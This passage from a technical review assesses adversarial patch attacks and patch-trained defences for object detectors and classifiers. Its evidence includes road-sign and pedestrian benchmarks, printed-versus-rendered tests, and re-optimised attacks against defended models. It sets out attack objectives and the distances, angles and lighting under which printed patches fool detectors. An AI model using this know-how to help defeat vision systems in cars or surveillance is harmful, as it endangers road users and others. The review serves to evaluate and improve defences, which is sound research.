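Hingun and colleagues conclude that success rates on synthetic signs do not predict those on photographed ones. This is certainly true of the size of the rates, since the small patch fooled the undefended Faster R-CNN on 97.5% of synthetic stop signs but only 27.7% of photographed ones. Changing the range of rotations in the synthetic test could also shift the success rate by 20 to 40 percentage points for many signs.

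The published scores suggest that the order of the sign classes is mostly preserved, although the researchers say it isn't. Spearman's rank correlation between the synthetic and photographed success rates of the 11 classes is about 0.85 for both undefended detectors, Faster R-CNN and YOLOF. The relationship is easy to miss in a graph because many synthetic scores are at or near the maximum. For YOLOF, seven classes had a synthetic success rate of 100%, but their rates on photographs ranged from 25% to 89%.

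The synthetic test also correctly showed the direction of the training effect for all three detectors and all three patch sizes, but it greatly understated the benefit. With the small patch, training reduced Faster R-CNN's failures by 40% on synthetic signs and by 87% on photographed ones.

Lighting explains part of the gap. Leaving out the lighting step, so that the patch kept its full contrast, lowered mAP under attack from 53.2% to 39.3% for the undefended Faster R-CNN and from 47.4% to 30.6% for the undefended YOLOF. Replacing the perspective warp with simple shifting and resizing lowered mAP by only 3.3 and 1.4 points. A digital test that pastes bright, high-contrast patches onto dim signs therefore gives the attacker a large advantage. The comparison did not include the patch-trained detectors, so it is unclear how much of their better performance on photographs is also due to lighting.

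### A detector that did better with patches

The patch-trained DINO found more of the signs when they had a patch than when they were clean. On the 100-class version, it missed or mislabelled 9.4% of clean signs, but only 1.8% with the small patch, 1.2% with the medium one and 3.6% with the large one. Its mAP rose from 74.2% on clean signs to 80.6% with the small patch.

Hingun and colleagues suspect that DINO overfitted to some adversarial patches, and don't think the result clearly shows that their attack was weak. On their conference poster, they describe the training as very effective against universal patches but add that it "seems to also overfit to the attack".

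This could happen if DINO learned to use the patch as a cue. If the training patches were usually on signs, a colourful square would help the detector find them. The patch might also help it classify the sign, since an attack on a stop sign may produce a different-looking pattern from an attack on a speed limit sign. Patches can help recognition, and *Unadversarial Examples* (2020) describes patterns designed for that purpose.

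Earlier classifiers trained on faint noise could also be more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) found this effect with noise made in a single gradient step. The attack used the correct label to calculate the noise, so the noise contained information about the label. The effect disappeared when the attack did not use the correct label, although *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) found it even without the label. Both papers studied single-step attacks, so the same mechanism may not apply to REAP's stronger ones.

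On REAP-S, DINO's mAP was 65.7% without a patch and between 72.7% and 79.6% with patches made for other detectors or for synthetic signs. These results fit the idea that DINO learned a general cue, because unfamiliar patches should have helped less if it had memorised only the exact patterns from its training. However, the patches may have shared a style because they came from similar attacks.

Hingun and colleagues also covered each sign with a single patch 50 inches wide. The patch fooled the other five detectors on more than 99% of signs, but the trained DINO on only 66%. Against the trained DINO, the attack succeeded on 2% of small diamonds and 95% of large ones, so the detector could often recognise the shape but not the size. The researchers suggest that it relied on the sign's outline, or that the attack failed to find a good patch. On the 100-class version, where shape is a weaker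 clue to the type of sign, the attack success rate was 78%.

A detector that uses patches as cues might report a sign wherever someone sticks a patch, for example on a lamp post. REAP can't reveal this problem because all its patches are on signs. Two simple checks would be to test the detector with patches on other objects and with random-noise patches on the signs.

### The search for a stronger attack

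The low success rates surprised Hingun and colleagues, so they tried several other attacks. The table shows the success rates of small patches against the three patch-trained detectors on REAP-S, in per cent.

| Attack | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-optimised, one patch per class | 5.1 | 17.7 | 0.1 |
| Re-optimised, one patch per sign | 16.0 | 28.2 | 2.7 |
| Fixed, made for an undefended detector | 3.2 | 13.5 | 0.0 |
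| Fixed, made for another patch-trained detector | 7.0 | 7.9 | 0.1–0.2 |
| Fixed, made for synthetic signs | 2.7 | 12.2 | 0.4 |

YOLOF's 17.7% is higher than the 12.7% in the main results and matches the score of RP2, a second attack the researchers tried. The main results therefore do not show YOLOF's performance against the strongest patch the researchers found.

If the defence worked only by making gradients useless to the attacker, fixed patches from other detectors should have done better than re-optimised ones. They mostly did worse, which the researchers take as a sign that the robustness is real. However, patches made for the trained YOLOF fooled the trained Faster R-CNN on 7.0% of signs, compared with 5.1% for patches made for Faster R-CNN itself. The search had therefore missed better patches, though 7.0% is still low.

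Making a new patch for every sign roughly tripled the success rate against Faster R-CNN. Hingun and colleagues treat these rates as an upper bound for all other attacks, which would be true if the search always found the best patch. To save computing time, they used 100 steps per sign instead of 1,000. More steps might have raised the rates, as they did against Rao and colleagues' CIFAR10 classifiers. Like other image-specific attacks, this one would be nearly impossible with a printed patch.

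In the last check, the researchers added random colour changes or random noise to the EOT step, which already rotated the patch by up to 15 degrees. They optimised patches with each change at three strengths and tested them on the 100-class version. Neither change made much difference. The trained YOLOF's false negative rate rose from 22.5% to at most 23.6% with the small patch, and the trained DINO's from 1.2% to at most 1.4% with the medium one. The test did not include the trained Faster R-CNN.

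This result is weak evidence about the value of EOT for printed patches. Varying colours and adding noise prepares a patch for the printer and the camera, but REAP's rendering includes neither printing errors nor new sensor noise. Biton and colleagues found that a real camera's pixel values change considerably within a short time, even in a controlled setting. A patch prepared for such changes might work better in print without working any better in REAP.

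Digital attacks on other road-sign classifiers were much more successful. In *Adversarial Robustness Through Artifact Design*, Shua, David and Sharif (2024) trained classifiers with the rectangle method of Wu and colleagues, then attacked them with four small stickers covering about 5% of the image. Accuracy fell from 95.8% to 67.5% for one classifier and from 92.5% to 45.3% for another. The attacker could choose the best sticker positions and colours for each image, whereas most of REAP's attacks used one pattern for a whole class of signs. The models and images also differed, but the results suggest that REAP's low success rates are partly due to its limits on the attacker.

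Hingun and colleagues tentatively conclude that the patch-trained detectors are robust on REAP, and call for further research before anyone relies on this.

### What the results suggest about printed patches

REAP makes it plausible that patch training would protect a detector from a small printed patch on a road sign. REAP re-optimised the patches and used varied photographs, and most of what its rendering leaves out, such as faded ink and blur, would probably weaken the attack further. The case is much weaker for large patches, which still fooled two of the three trained detectors on most signs.

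The rendering also leaves out changes that could affect the detector. A single contrast and brightness setting can't reproduce a shadow across half a sign or glare on a glossy sticker. Each photograph shows only one view, while a real car films the sign from many distances as it approaches. Newer tests imitate this approach by reconstructing the scene in 3D.

The 44 photographs of printed patches show that a small physical test was feasible. Suppose the researchers had printed patches made for each version of Faster R-CNN and photographed them 44 times. If the rendered success rates had held for printed patches and the detectors had found every clean sign, the patches would have worked in about 17 photographs for the undefended version and two for the trained one, which is enough to show a clear benefit from training.

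A test with 44 independent photographs would be too small to measure the remaining risk precisely. Even with no successes, the true rate could be as high as about 7% at 95% confidence, above the 5.1% measured on REAP-S. Shrestha and colleagues had this problem with their aerial patches. The simulated success rate was 12.1%, and from the printed test they could conclude only that the real rate was probably below 13.3%, so they could not tell whether printing had weakened the attack.

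## How lighting, distance and angle change the test

A printed patch that works from one metre away may fail from nine metres, from the side or in strong light. These changes can also make the model worse at finding the object when there is no patch. Several studies have systematically varied these conditions with printed patches. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested a range of defences, *AdvScene* compared printed patches with rendered ones, and Schack and colleagues compared them with pasted ones. None of these three tested a patch-trained model, so they mainly show how the conditions affect the attack.

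### Two effects in one score

Let $F_{\text{adv}}(c)$ be the model's failure rate with the patch under capture conditions $c$, and $F_{\text{clean}}(c)$ its failure rate without the patch under the same conditions. *AdvScene* calls the difference the attack gain:

$$G(c)=F_{\text{adv}}(c)-F_{\text{clean}}(c)$$

Suppose a detector misses 5% of people without patches and 45% of people with them at 3 metres. At 9 metres, it misses 30% without patches and 50% with them. The failure rate with patches has risen slightly, but the attack gain has halved, from 40 points to 20. Someone who photographed only people with patches would think the attack worked at least as well from far away.

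Patch training may make the patch less harmful and also make the model worse at recognising small or dark objects. A fair comparison therefore needs failure rates with and without the patch, for both the patch-trained model and the one trained without patches.

Attack gain is capped, however, by how often the model fails without the patch. If it already misses 90% of people at some distance, the patch can add at most 10 percentage points. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Luo and Yuan, 2026) avoids this by counting only images in which the model still finds the person behind a plain grey square of the same size. It compares six detectors with five vision-language models, which take an image and a written request and can return a box around the object. Without any patch, one of these, InternVL3-2B, found the person in 99% of everyday photographs from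 COCO but in only 28% of street images taken from a moving vehicle. The grey-square test left 305 of the 999 street images, and the adversarial patch caused a failure in 35% of those. A plain failure rate over all 999 would have attributed to the patch hundreds of failures that happen without it.

Liang and colleagues' October 2026 framework has "physical" in its title, but they pasted every patch into an image file. "Physical" describes the kind of attacker they assume, and they list the lack of printed patches as a limitation.

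### Distance

The phone that Zheng and colleagues used, an iPhone 16 Pro, shows how quickly a patch shrinks. Apple lists its main camera as having a 24 mm lens and 48 megapixels. The 24 mm is an equivalent for 35 mm film, whose frame has a diagonal of 43.3 mm. A photograph in the phone's 4:3 format with that diagonal would be 34.6 mm wide. If software then shrinks the photograph to 416 pixels wide, the size of the digital images in the same study, the focal length in pixels is

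$$f = 416\times\frac{24}{34.6}\approx 288$$

and a 30 cm patch at 3 metres is $288\times0.3/3\approx29$ pixels wide.

| Distance | Width of a 30 cm patch | Height of a 1.7 m person | Patch's share of a square crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 29 pixels | 163 pixels | 0.9% |
| 6 m | 14 pixels | 82 pixels | 0.2% |
| 9 m | 10 pixels | 54 pixels | 0.1% |

The last column assumes that a classifier receives the largest square that fits in the photograph. Gittings and colleagues trained their classifiers on patches covering 1% to 25% of the image, so even at 3 metres this patch is slightly smaller than any in their training. Their digital tests with patches covering 10% and 25% of the image correspond to close-ups, with this patch about 90 cm and 55 cm from the camera respectively.

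Li and colleagues chose their training sizes differently. In PBCAT, the side of the square that holds the patch depends on the width $w$ and height $h$ of the object's box:

$$s=\lambda\sqrt{w^2+h^2}$$

The constant $\lambda$ is the same for every object. A person and the patch on their chest shrink together in the image as the person moves away, so the ratio of their sizes is the same at any distance. This kind of training covers a patch at 9 metres as long as the training photographs include people about 54 pixels tall.

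Most of the detail in this example disappears when software shrinks the photograph. At the full 48 megapixels, the picture is about 8,000 pixels wide and the patch at 9 metres is about 185 pixels wide. A system that examines full-resolution crops would give both the attacker and the detector much more detail, so the distance at which a patch fails depends on the software as well as the camera.

Bagley and colleagues measured both effects of distance on an undefended detector. They filmed life-sized cardboard cut-outs of six celebrities from 2 to 9 metres in a laboratory with controlled lighting. They displayed the patches on a screen in front of the cut-outs rather than printing them, so they could swap patches without moving anything. They also tested a black screen and random noise. The detector's scores for the cut-outs generally fell with distance even without an adversarial patch, and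 the patches' own effect weakened. But there were large, unexplained spikes in both directions, so testing at only two or three distances may give a misleading trend.

Distance can also affect defences that have to find the patch, because a distant patch appears smaller in the image. In digital tests by Zheng and colleagues, defences located large patches more accurately than small ones, but the detector still found fewer people when the patches were large. A distant patch is therefore harder to find but also does less harm.

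### Angle

A flat patch turned away from the camera by an angle $\theta$ appears $\cos\theta$ times as wide as it does face-on. At 6 metres and 60 degrees, the patch in the example is 14 pixels high and 7 pixels wide.

At a steep viewing angle, a flat road sign narrows by the same factor as the patch on it, so the sign is harder to recognise and the attack is weaker. A person seen from the side is still nearly as easy to detect, but a patch on their chest almost disappears. Tests on people that include steep angles therefore tend to make any defence look good.

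Schack and colleagues rotated the printed patch but not the objects, which isolates the effect of rotation on the attack. The table shows an undefended YOLOv5's average confidence in three objects as the patch rotated away from the camera about one axis.

| Object | No patch | −60° | −30° | 0° | 30° | 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| Bottle | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.64 |
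| Cup | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.14 | 0 | 0 | 0.14 |

For the person and the bottle, the patch lost most of its effect at 60 degrees in either direction. For the cup, the patch still worked at 60 degrees on one side but hardly at all on the other, so a test should include both sides. Bagley and colleagues also expected patches to be strongest from straight ahead and found this only roughly true. Some patches still worked at the steepest angles they tried.

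### Light

With a fixed exposure, dim light lowers the contrast of both the patch and the object, but the relative brightness of the pattern's parts stays the same. Too much light pushes the patch's lighter colours to the maximum pixel value, so they all turn white and that part of the pattern is lost.

Schack and colleagues kept the exposure fixed and varied a lamp so that the room measured between 4 and 61 lux. Dimming the lamp made little difference to the printed patch's effect. When the image became overexposed, the undefended detector's mAP returned to its level without a patch, so the light had disabled the attack and left the detector working. When they changed the brightness digitally instead, the pasted patch stayed effective at every level. A digital brightness test would therefore have overstated the attack's effectiveness in strong light.

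In dim light, most phones automatically keep the shutter open longer, which adds motion blur, or amplify the signal, which also amplifies the noise. A pixel that collects $N$ photons has random noise of about $\sqrt{N}$, so the signal is about $\sqrt{N}$ times the noise. With a quarter of the light, that ratio halves. Noise affects fine patterns most, but it also hides the edges of the object.

Dim light probably makes a patch-trained model more robust to the patch but less accurate otherwise. The model has usually trained on full-contrast patches, which REAP showed are a stronger attack than patches relit to match a scene. But if its training photographs were mostly taken in daylight, it may miss a dimly lit person even without a patch.

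### Thirty printed patches and one phone

Zheng and colleagues ran the broadest of these tests on defences. They printed 30 of 94 types of patch and used the phone to take 540 frames of people at five light levels, at distances of 3, 6 and 9 metres, and at angles from −90 to 90 degrees. The patches had been optimised against undefended detectors, so the test used fixed patches.

The attacks weakened as the camera moved back to 9 metres, with average precision for people rising from 60% to 85%. The defences did worst when the patch was within 30 degrees of facing the camera, where average precision was 30–50% lower than at other angles. Brighter light weakened the attacks and improved the defences' performance, which fits the overexposure result. However, the paper numbers its light levels from 1 to 5 without giving measurements.

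From these frames, Zheng and colleagues conclude that defences that do well digitally generally do well in print. The test is rather limited for such a broad conclusion. It used only 18 frames for each type of patch, barely more than the 15 combinations of light and distance, even before varying the angle. If the angles were spread evenly, about a third of the frames showed the patch at less than half its full width, which makes those frames poor tests of a defence. The paper reports the printed scores only in graphs and gives no measure of how closely the digital and printed rankings agree.

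The exception was PAD, which masks areas that don't fit in with their surroundings. In the digital tests it raised average precision from 31% to 76%, almost as high as the best defence, but many others did better against printed patches. PAD could still find and remove the printed patches, but it often misidentified people as patches and masked them too. This problem was hard to see in the digital tests, where PAD lowered average precision on clean image files by only about one point. But it had also done badly on the supermarket photographs in Superstore when there was no patch. Its problem seems to be with real photographs of objects rather than with printed patches, and clean photographs from the same positions would have shown whether that is true.

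### Was any of the defended detectors patch-trained?

Of the benchmark's 11 defences, only AD-YOLO, which Ji and colleagues trained to find patches as well as people, changes the detector's training. The others clean up the image, mask parts of it or add a separate network. Some of those networks, such as SAC's, were trained on adversarial patches, but the detector itself stays the same.

According to its supplement, *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* masked the areas inside AD-YOLO's "patch" boxes, as it did for the other defences, so even AD-YOLO was not used as a patch-trained detector. On clean images, 10 of the 11 detectors had the same average precision to two decimal places with and without AD-YOLO, which would be very unlikely if they had been retrained.

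The results therefore apply to patch-trained models only by analogy. They suggest that a network trained on digital patches can often find printed ones, as the patch-finding detector did on APRICOT. They don't show whether a detector trained to recognise a person despite the patch would still do so at 9 metres or in poor light. PAD's failure is still a warning, because a patch-trained detector could also fail on printed patches by mishandling the object rather than the patch.

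### One patch seen from thousands of positions

*AdvScene*, from May 2026, renders a fixed patch from many more positions than anyone could photograph. The researchers film a real scene from many angles and reconstruct it as a cloud of small, semi-transparent coloured blobs, a technique called Gaussian splatting. They optimise a patch for one view and fix it to the object's surface in the reconstruction, so that software can render the same patch from any camera position.

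To check the renderings, they printed a patch for each of seven scenes, three with road signs and one each with a laptop, a book, an envelope and a binder. They photographed the patches and rendered them from the same positions, then showed both sets of images to an undefended classifier. They also tried a simpler method, which warps the patch in two dimensions and pastes it onto the rendered scene. The table shows how often the classifier gave the attacker's target label, in per cent.

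| Distance | Angle | Printed | *AdvScene* | Pasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.6 | 58.6 | 50.0 |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.2 | 31.7 | 57.7 |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.2 | 0.0 | 59.9 |
| 1–3 m | Under 15° | 60.7 | 63.7 | 44.5 |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 49.0 | 53.4 | 47.2 |
| 1–3 m | Over 45° | 66.9 | 61.6 | 55.6 |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.7 | 42.2 | 13.9 |
| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.2 | 34.8 | 8.3 |
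| All | All | 45.3 | 46.0 | 51.7 |

The paper reports 99.3% agreement between the printed and rendered results, but this compares only the overall rates, where errors in opposite directions cancel out. Across the eight separate conditions, *AdvScene* is off by about 6 percentage points on average and the pasted patches by 19. *AdvScene* is clearly more accurate up to 3 metres. Beyond that, it overstates the printed patch's success by 15 to 17 points, perhaps because small errors in the reconstruction matter more when the object appears small.

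From close up and at a steep angle, the printed patch almost never worked, while the digitally pasted version succeeded 60% of the time. A digital test could therefore make a patch look dangerous from positions where it is harmless. At 1–3 metres, however, the printed patch worked best at the steepest angles, so angle isn't the only factor. The close-up and 1–3 metre results may come from different objects, and seven scenes are too few to separate the effect of the object from that of the angle.

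The researchers then rendered 59 single-object scenes and 28 street scenes, with 2,457 views of each. They changed nine camera settings one at a time and tested three classifiers and two detectors. Patches worked best near the view they were made for and usually lost much of their effect as the camera moved away. Rolling the camera mattered less, since it leaves the patch's size and shape almost unchanged. In the street scenes, the loss differed between left and right because a car passes a sign on one side. Patches made without EOT barely worked from any other view. Simulating changes of position and shape during optimisation gave most of the improvement, while simulating only blur or camera noise gave almost none.

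None of the five models was adversarially trained against patches, and the tests did not vary the lighting. Researchers could use the same renderings to test a classifier or detector that was trained this way, without taking new photographs, at least against fixed patches.

### Controls for a printed test

The photographs that Gittings and colleagues took for *Vax-a-Net* had no controlled distances, angles or lighting, and even the more systematic tests lack some of the comparisons needed to judge patch training. A printed test of a patch-trained model needs at least these controls:

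- A clean photograph from every position, under the same light. This gives $F_{\text{clean}}(c)$ for the defended and the undefended model.
- A printed patch of random noise, of the same size and in the same place. In digital tests by Bagley and colleagues, a noise patch lowered average precision from 100% to 92% for YOLOv2 but to 78% for DETR, so the effect of covering part of a person has to be measured for each model.
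- Several adversarial patches, with at least two prints of each. One patch may be unusually weak, and one print may have poor colours. A screen removes differences between prints, but it also removes the printing that the test is meant to examine.
- A record of the exposure settings, the measured light and the patch's width in pixels when it reaches the model. Without the pixel width, readers can't compare the test with the patch sizes used in training.
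- Separate results for each distance, angle and light level, with the number of photographs. *AdvScene* does this for distance and angle, and *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) also examines the two separately for patches worn by volunteers.

Such a test can be small. Three distances, three angles and two light levels make 18 positions. Five patches with two prints each, plus the clean scene and the noise patch, require 12 photographs per position, or 216 altogether. Both models can classify the same photographs. Five more patches, optimised against the defended model, would bring the total to 396, fewer than the 540 frames that Zheng and colleagues took.

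Each distance would then have 60 photographs of each set of patches. If an attack succeeded in half of them, the 95% interval would run from about 38% to 62%. The true uncertainty would be larger, because the 60 photographs show only five different patches. For a single position, with 10 photographs, the interval would be 24% to 76%, so only a very large effect could be detected.

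## Patches optimised again, over many transformations, against the defended model

An attacker who has a patch-trained model's weights can optimise the patch again against that model. In digital tests, this has restored nearly all of the attack's success against some patch-trained detectors and very little against others. EOT alone doesn't restore it, because averaging over lighting and viewpoints makes a patch robust to filming conditions but doesn't adapt it to the defence. I found no printed test of a re-optimised patch against a patch-trained classifier or detector. The closest test used printed clothes against a detector trained on faint noise.

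### What EOT can and cannot recover

A digital patch made for an undefended model is less effective when it is printed and photographed for a defended one, for two reasons. First, printing and capture blur the pattern and shift its colours. The attacker can reduce this loss with expectation over transformation (EOT), without knowing anything about the defence. Second, patch training changes how the model responds to the pattern. To counter that, the attacker needs the defended weights or a model that closely resembles the defended one.

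EOT also has a mathematical limit. Let $S(p,c)$ be the success rate of patch $p$ under conditions $c$, such as a particular light level and viewing angle. No patch can beat the best one for those conditions, so

$$S(p,c)\le\max_{q}S(q,c)$$

for every $p$ and $c$. Averaging both sides over the conditions, and then choosing the best $p$ on the left, gives

$$\max_{p}\ \mathbb{E}_{c}\left[S(p,c)\right]\le\mathbb{E}_{c}\left[\max_{q}S(q,c)\right]$$

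The left side is the best average a single patch can achieve, which is what EOT optimises for. The right side allows a different patch for every condition, which is easy in image files but impossible with one printed sticker. The two sides are equal only if one patch is the best, or tied for the best, in every condition. The patch EOT finds is therefore a good compromise, but it is never stronger on average than patches tailored to each condition.

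Suppose an attacker can choose between three patches, and the camera sees the chosen patch in bright light half the time and in dim light the other half. The table gives made-up success rates, in per cent, before and after a developer trains the model on patches A and C.

| Patch | Before, bright | Before, dim | Before, average | After, bright | After, dim | After, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
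| A | 90 | 10 | 50 | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| B | 20 | 80 | 50 | 10 | 60 | 35 |
| C | 70 | 60 | 65 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Best for each condition | 90 | 80 | 85 | 20 | 60 | 40 |

Before training, EOT selects patch C because it has the highest average, 65%, although it is not the best patch in either light. It stays below the limit of 85%.

After training, patch C works only 10% of the time. Running EOT again on the old weights would select C again. An attacker who has the new weights but optimises for bright light alone would choose patch A, which also averages 10%. Only an attacker who uses both the new weights and EOT finds patch B, which works 35% of the time on average.

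If the developer had also trained on B and cut its success to 10% in both lights, the attacker would have gained nothing by re-optimising. A real attacker chooses from an enormous number of patterns, so the outcome depends on whether the search can find a patch that, like B, still works after training.

### Re-optimised patches against defended detectors

A year after *Vax-a-Net*, Gittings and colleagues applied the same kind of training to detectors in *Defending Object Detection Networks Against Adversarial Patch Attacks*. A generator produced patches for all 80 COCO object classes while the detector learned to ignore them. The defended detectors lost less than one point of mAP on clean images.

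For the tests, they optimised the patch pixels directly, following the method that Braunegg and colleagues had used for the printed patches in APRICOT. Each patch is meant to make the detector report an object that isn't there. It minimises

$$L_G=L(A(p,x,l,t),\,C(l,t))+\mathrm{Print}(p)+\mathrm{TV}(p)$$

where $L$ is the detector's ordinary training loss and $A$ pastes the patch $p$ into the image $x$. $C$ supplies a false "correct answer", namely a box around the patch with the attacker's label. The last two terms favour printable colours and smooth patterns. The position was random, the patch covered 5–25% of the image, and the rotation varied by up to 20 degrees in either direction. The attack was therefore a form of EOT with some preparation for printing, although every test was digital.

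The table shows mAP over ten target classes. The last column gives the results for a patch of random noise, which covers part of the image without attacking the detector. The small and large versions of a detector differ in the network that extracts features from the image.

| Detector | Undefended, patch made for it | Defended, fixed patch | Defended, re-optimised patch | Defended, noise patch |
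|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, small | 3.9 | 33.1 | 5.6 | 36.4 |
| Faster R-CNN, large | 4.5 | 36.6 | 7.3 | 38.9 |
| RetinaNet | 3.5 | 30.9 | 4.4 | 33.9 |
| Mask R-CNN, small | 4.0 | 28.3 | 7.9 | 37.1 |
| Mask R-CNN, large | 4.4 | 40.6 | 14.9 | 40.4 |

For the small Faster R-CNN, the fixed patch lowered mAP by only about 3 points more than random noise did. The re-optimised patch lowered it by 31 points more than noise, almost exactly as much as the original patch had lowered the undefended detector's mAP. Both patches came from the same optimisation over positions, sizes and angles (EOT), so the difference between their results (33.1 and 5.6) is due to optimising against the defended weights. EOT without those weights regained almost none of the patch's original effect.

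The defence worked somewhat better on the large Mask R-CNN, where the re-optimised patch did about three quarters as much damage, relative to noise, as the original patch did to the undefended version.

Because these patches invent objects, an mAP of 5.6 may reflect false boxes more than missed objects. The paper does not report recall separately.

Gittings and colleagues made a second set of patches with a method that favours more natural-looking textures. These patches hardly needed to be optimised against the defended weights. Fixed ones reduced the defended small Faster R-CNN to 9.7, and re-optimised ones reduced it to 5.1. The researchers think their generator probably never produced anything similar enough to these patches during training. They also suggest that too little training or a poor choice of optimiser may explain why the generator missed so many effective attacks.

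### A large, changing set of patches

Metzen and colleagues designed meta adversarial training to give the model more varied patches to learn from. For Tiny ImageNet, the procedure begins with 1,000 stored patches, each a shrunken training photograph. Every stored patch has its own target class, so that the patches don't all end up exploiting the same weakness, and its own step size, so that some change quickly and others slowly. For each training image, the procedure then does the following:

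1. It draws five stored patches at random, tries each at a random position and keeps the one with the highest loss.
2. It improves that patch with five gradient steps towards its target class. The result is $\xi$.
3. It pastes $\xi$ into the image and updates the model's weights, using the correct label.
4. It moves the stored patch $\Xi$ a quarter of the way towards the improved one:

$$\Xi\leftarrow0.75\,\Xi+0.25\,\xi$$

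The last step moves the stored patch only slightly toward $\xi$ because $\xi$ fits one image and one position. Replacing the stored patch with $\xi$ would discard much of what earlier images had contributed. Over many updates, the stored patches become good starting points for universal attacks on the current model, so five steps can achieve what would otherwise take many more.

The table shows accuracy in per cent against patches covering 14% of the image. The first two columns differ only in the attack's starting pattern. In the third, a filter removed fine detail from the patch. In the fourth, the attack started from patches found at earlier stages of the model's training.

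| Training | Random start | Real-image start | Smooth patches | Earlier patches | Worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (undefended) | 3 | 3 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| One evolving patch | 41 | 9 | 15 | 12 | 9 |
| Full method | 56 | 55 | 53 | 55 | 53 |
| Full method, stored patches begun as noise | 56 | 32 | 26 | 52 | 23 |
| Full method, one gradient step per image | 55 | 53 | 53 | 46 | 45 |

A different starting pattern alone lowered accuracy from 41% to 9% for the earlier defence, which used one evolving patch. The full method gave almost the same result in every column.

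Storing many patches was not enough by itself. When the 1,000 stored patches began as random noise, worst-case accuracy fell to 23%, although the model still matched the full method against attacks that also began as noise.

The traffic-light detectors showed the same weakness. With a single evolving patch in training, mAP was 0.40 under attacks that started from noise but 0.26 under the smooth patches. With ten stored patches cut from real images, the worst-case mAP was 0.38. Attacks on this detector converged on similar red and cyan patterns from different starting points, which makes it more likely that the search had found the strongest available patch and that even this patch didn't work very well.

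All these attacks averaged over images and positions but not over rotation, size or lighting, so they were a narrow form of EOT. A printed attack would also need to average over those other transformations, and the defended models had not trained on any of them.

### Overfitting to the training attack

A patch-trained model overfits when it resists the patches its training attack produces but remains vulnerable to others. Gittings and colleagues' detectors overfitted to the style of their generator, and the classifier trained on one evolving patch overfitted to a starting pattern. A model can also overfit to the number of optimisation steps.

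In *Adversarial Pixel Masking*, Chiang, Chan and Wu (2021) fine-tuned the YOLOv3 detector on INRIA's pedestrian photographs with a patch on every person. The attacker optimised new patches for each test image, using the defended detector's weights. The table shows average precision for people, in per cent. The last three columns are for detectors trained on patches made with 30, 50 and 80 gradient steps.

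| Test image | Undefended | Trained on 30 steps | Trained on 50 steps | Trained on 80 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 87.4 | 88.9 | 82.3 | 84.0 |
| 30-step attack | 0.5 | 77.8 | – | – |
| 50-step attack | 0.0 | 67.8 | 97.4 | 97.6 |
| 100-step attack | 0.0 | 48.6 | 73.7 | 97.6 |
| 200-step attack | – | – | 65.0 | 67.2 |
| 300-step attack | – | – | 56.8 | 68.3 |

Patch training helped greatly at every attack strength that the researchers also tried on the undefended detector. But the score of the detector trained on 30-step patches dropped from 77.8 to 48.6 when the attacker took 100 steps. When the training patches were stronger, the attacker could still cause a drop but needed more steps. With 80-step training, average precision was 97.6 under a 100-step attack and 67.2 under a 200-step one.

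The very high scores are suspicious because they exceed the scores on clean images. Chiang and colleagues saw a similar effect with patches of random noise, which raised the first defended detector's average precision from 88.9 to 95.4. They suspect the detector used the patch as evidence of a person, since every person in the attacked training images wore one. The patch-trained DINO in *REAP* may have learned a similar shortcut with road signs.

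These results are evidence that a defence can look much better than it is when tested with an attack no stronger than the one used in training. The patches were image-specific, so 48.6% is not an estimate of how the detector would do on a real street.

### Why re-optimising did so little on road signs

In the rendered road-sign test, re-optimising the small patch raised its success rate against the patch-trained Faster R-CNN only from 3.2% to 5.1%. Adding colour changes or noise to EOT made little difference against the other two patch-trained detectors. The rendering left out printing errors and new camera noise, so there was little for these additions to compensate for.

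The small gain from optimising patches against the defended weights is harder to explain, because the same step restored nearly all of the attack's success for Gittings and colleagues. The tests differ in several ways at once.

Attack strength is probably not the main reason. The road-sign attack took 1,000 steps for each class of sign, while 100 steps were enough to seriously degrade the pedestrian detector of Chiang and colleagues. But each of their patches had to work on only one image, so each step had more effect. The road-sign search also missed some stronger patches.

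Patch size explains more. The small road-sign patch covered only about 9% of a standard stop sign, while Gittings and colleagues used patches covering 5–25% of the whole photograph. The trained Faster R-CNN on road signs and the classifier in *Vax-a-Net* were far more vulnerable to large re-optimised patches than to small ones. Metzen and colleagues found that their method outperformed the others only for patches smaller than 40×40 pixels, or about 39% of the image.

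The attacker's goal may matter as much as size. The road-sign patches had to hide or change a real sign, while those of Gittings and colleagues had to make the model report an object that wasn't there. Against the trained traffic-light detectors, creating false objects was clearly easier than hiding real ones. A detector can find a real object from the parts the patch leaves visible, whereas a patch that creates a false object only has to resemble one closely enough.

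The number of training patches is a weaker explanation, because the generator could produce any number of them. Their variety and strength seem to matter more. Hingun and colleagues kept improving their training patches from one pass through the data to the next, much as Metzen and colleagues did with their stored patches, so weak patches had time to become strong. A generator has to learn to produce strong patches for every class with a single set of weights, and it can easily settle on a narrow range of styles.

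Nobody has tested these explanations by changing one factor at a time on the same detector. It would be fairly easy to attack the generator-trained detectors with small patches that hide objects, and the road-sign detectors with patches that make them detect signs that aren't there. If the results swapped, the training method would matter less than the task.

Re-optimising also gained almost nothing against a defended model that estimates how far away each part of a picture is. *Self-supervised Adversarial Training of Monocular Depth Estimation against Physical-World Attacks* (2024) describes training on pictures of a car with an adversarial pattern on up to a tenth of its pixels. The optimisation used EOT over street scenes, viewing angles of up to 30 degrees and distances of 5 to 10 metres. A pattern optimised against the original model changed that model's estimate of the car's distance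 by 6.08 metres on average. A pattern optimised against the defended model changed its estimate by 0.25 metres, the same as a fixed pattern made for the original model.

This is a strong digital result, but the search may again have missed a more effective pattern. A pattern made for a differently trained model changed the defended model's estimate by 0.29 metres, slightly more than the re-optimised one did. The defence was also weaker for objects not used in its training. Re-optimised patterns caused errors of 0.65 to 1.62 metres for three other vehicles and a traffic barrier.

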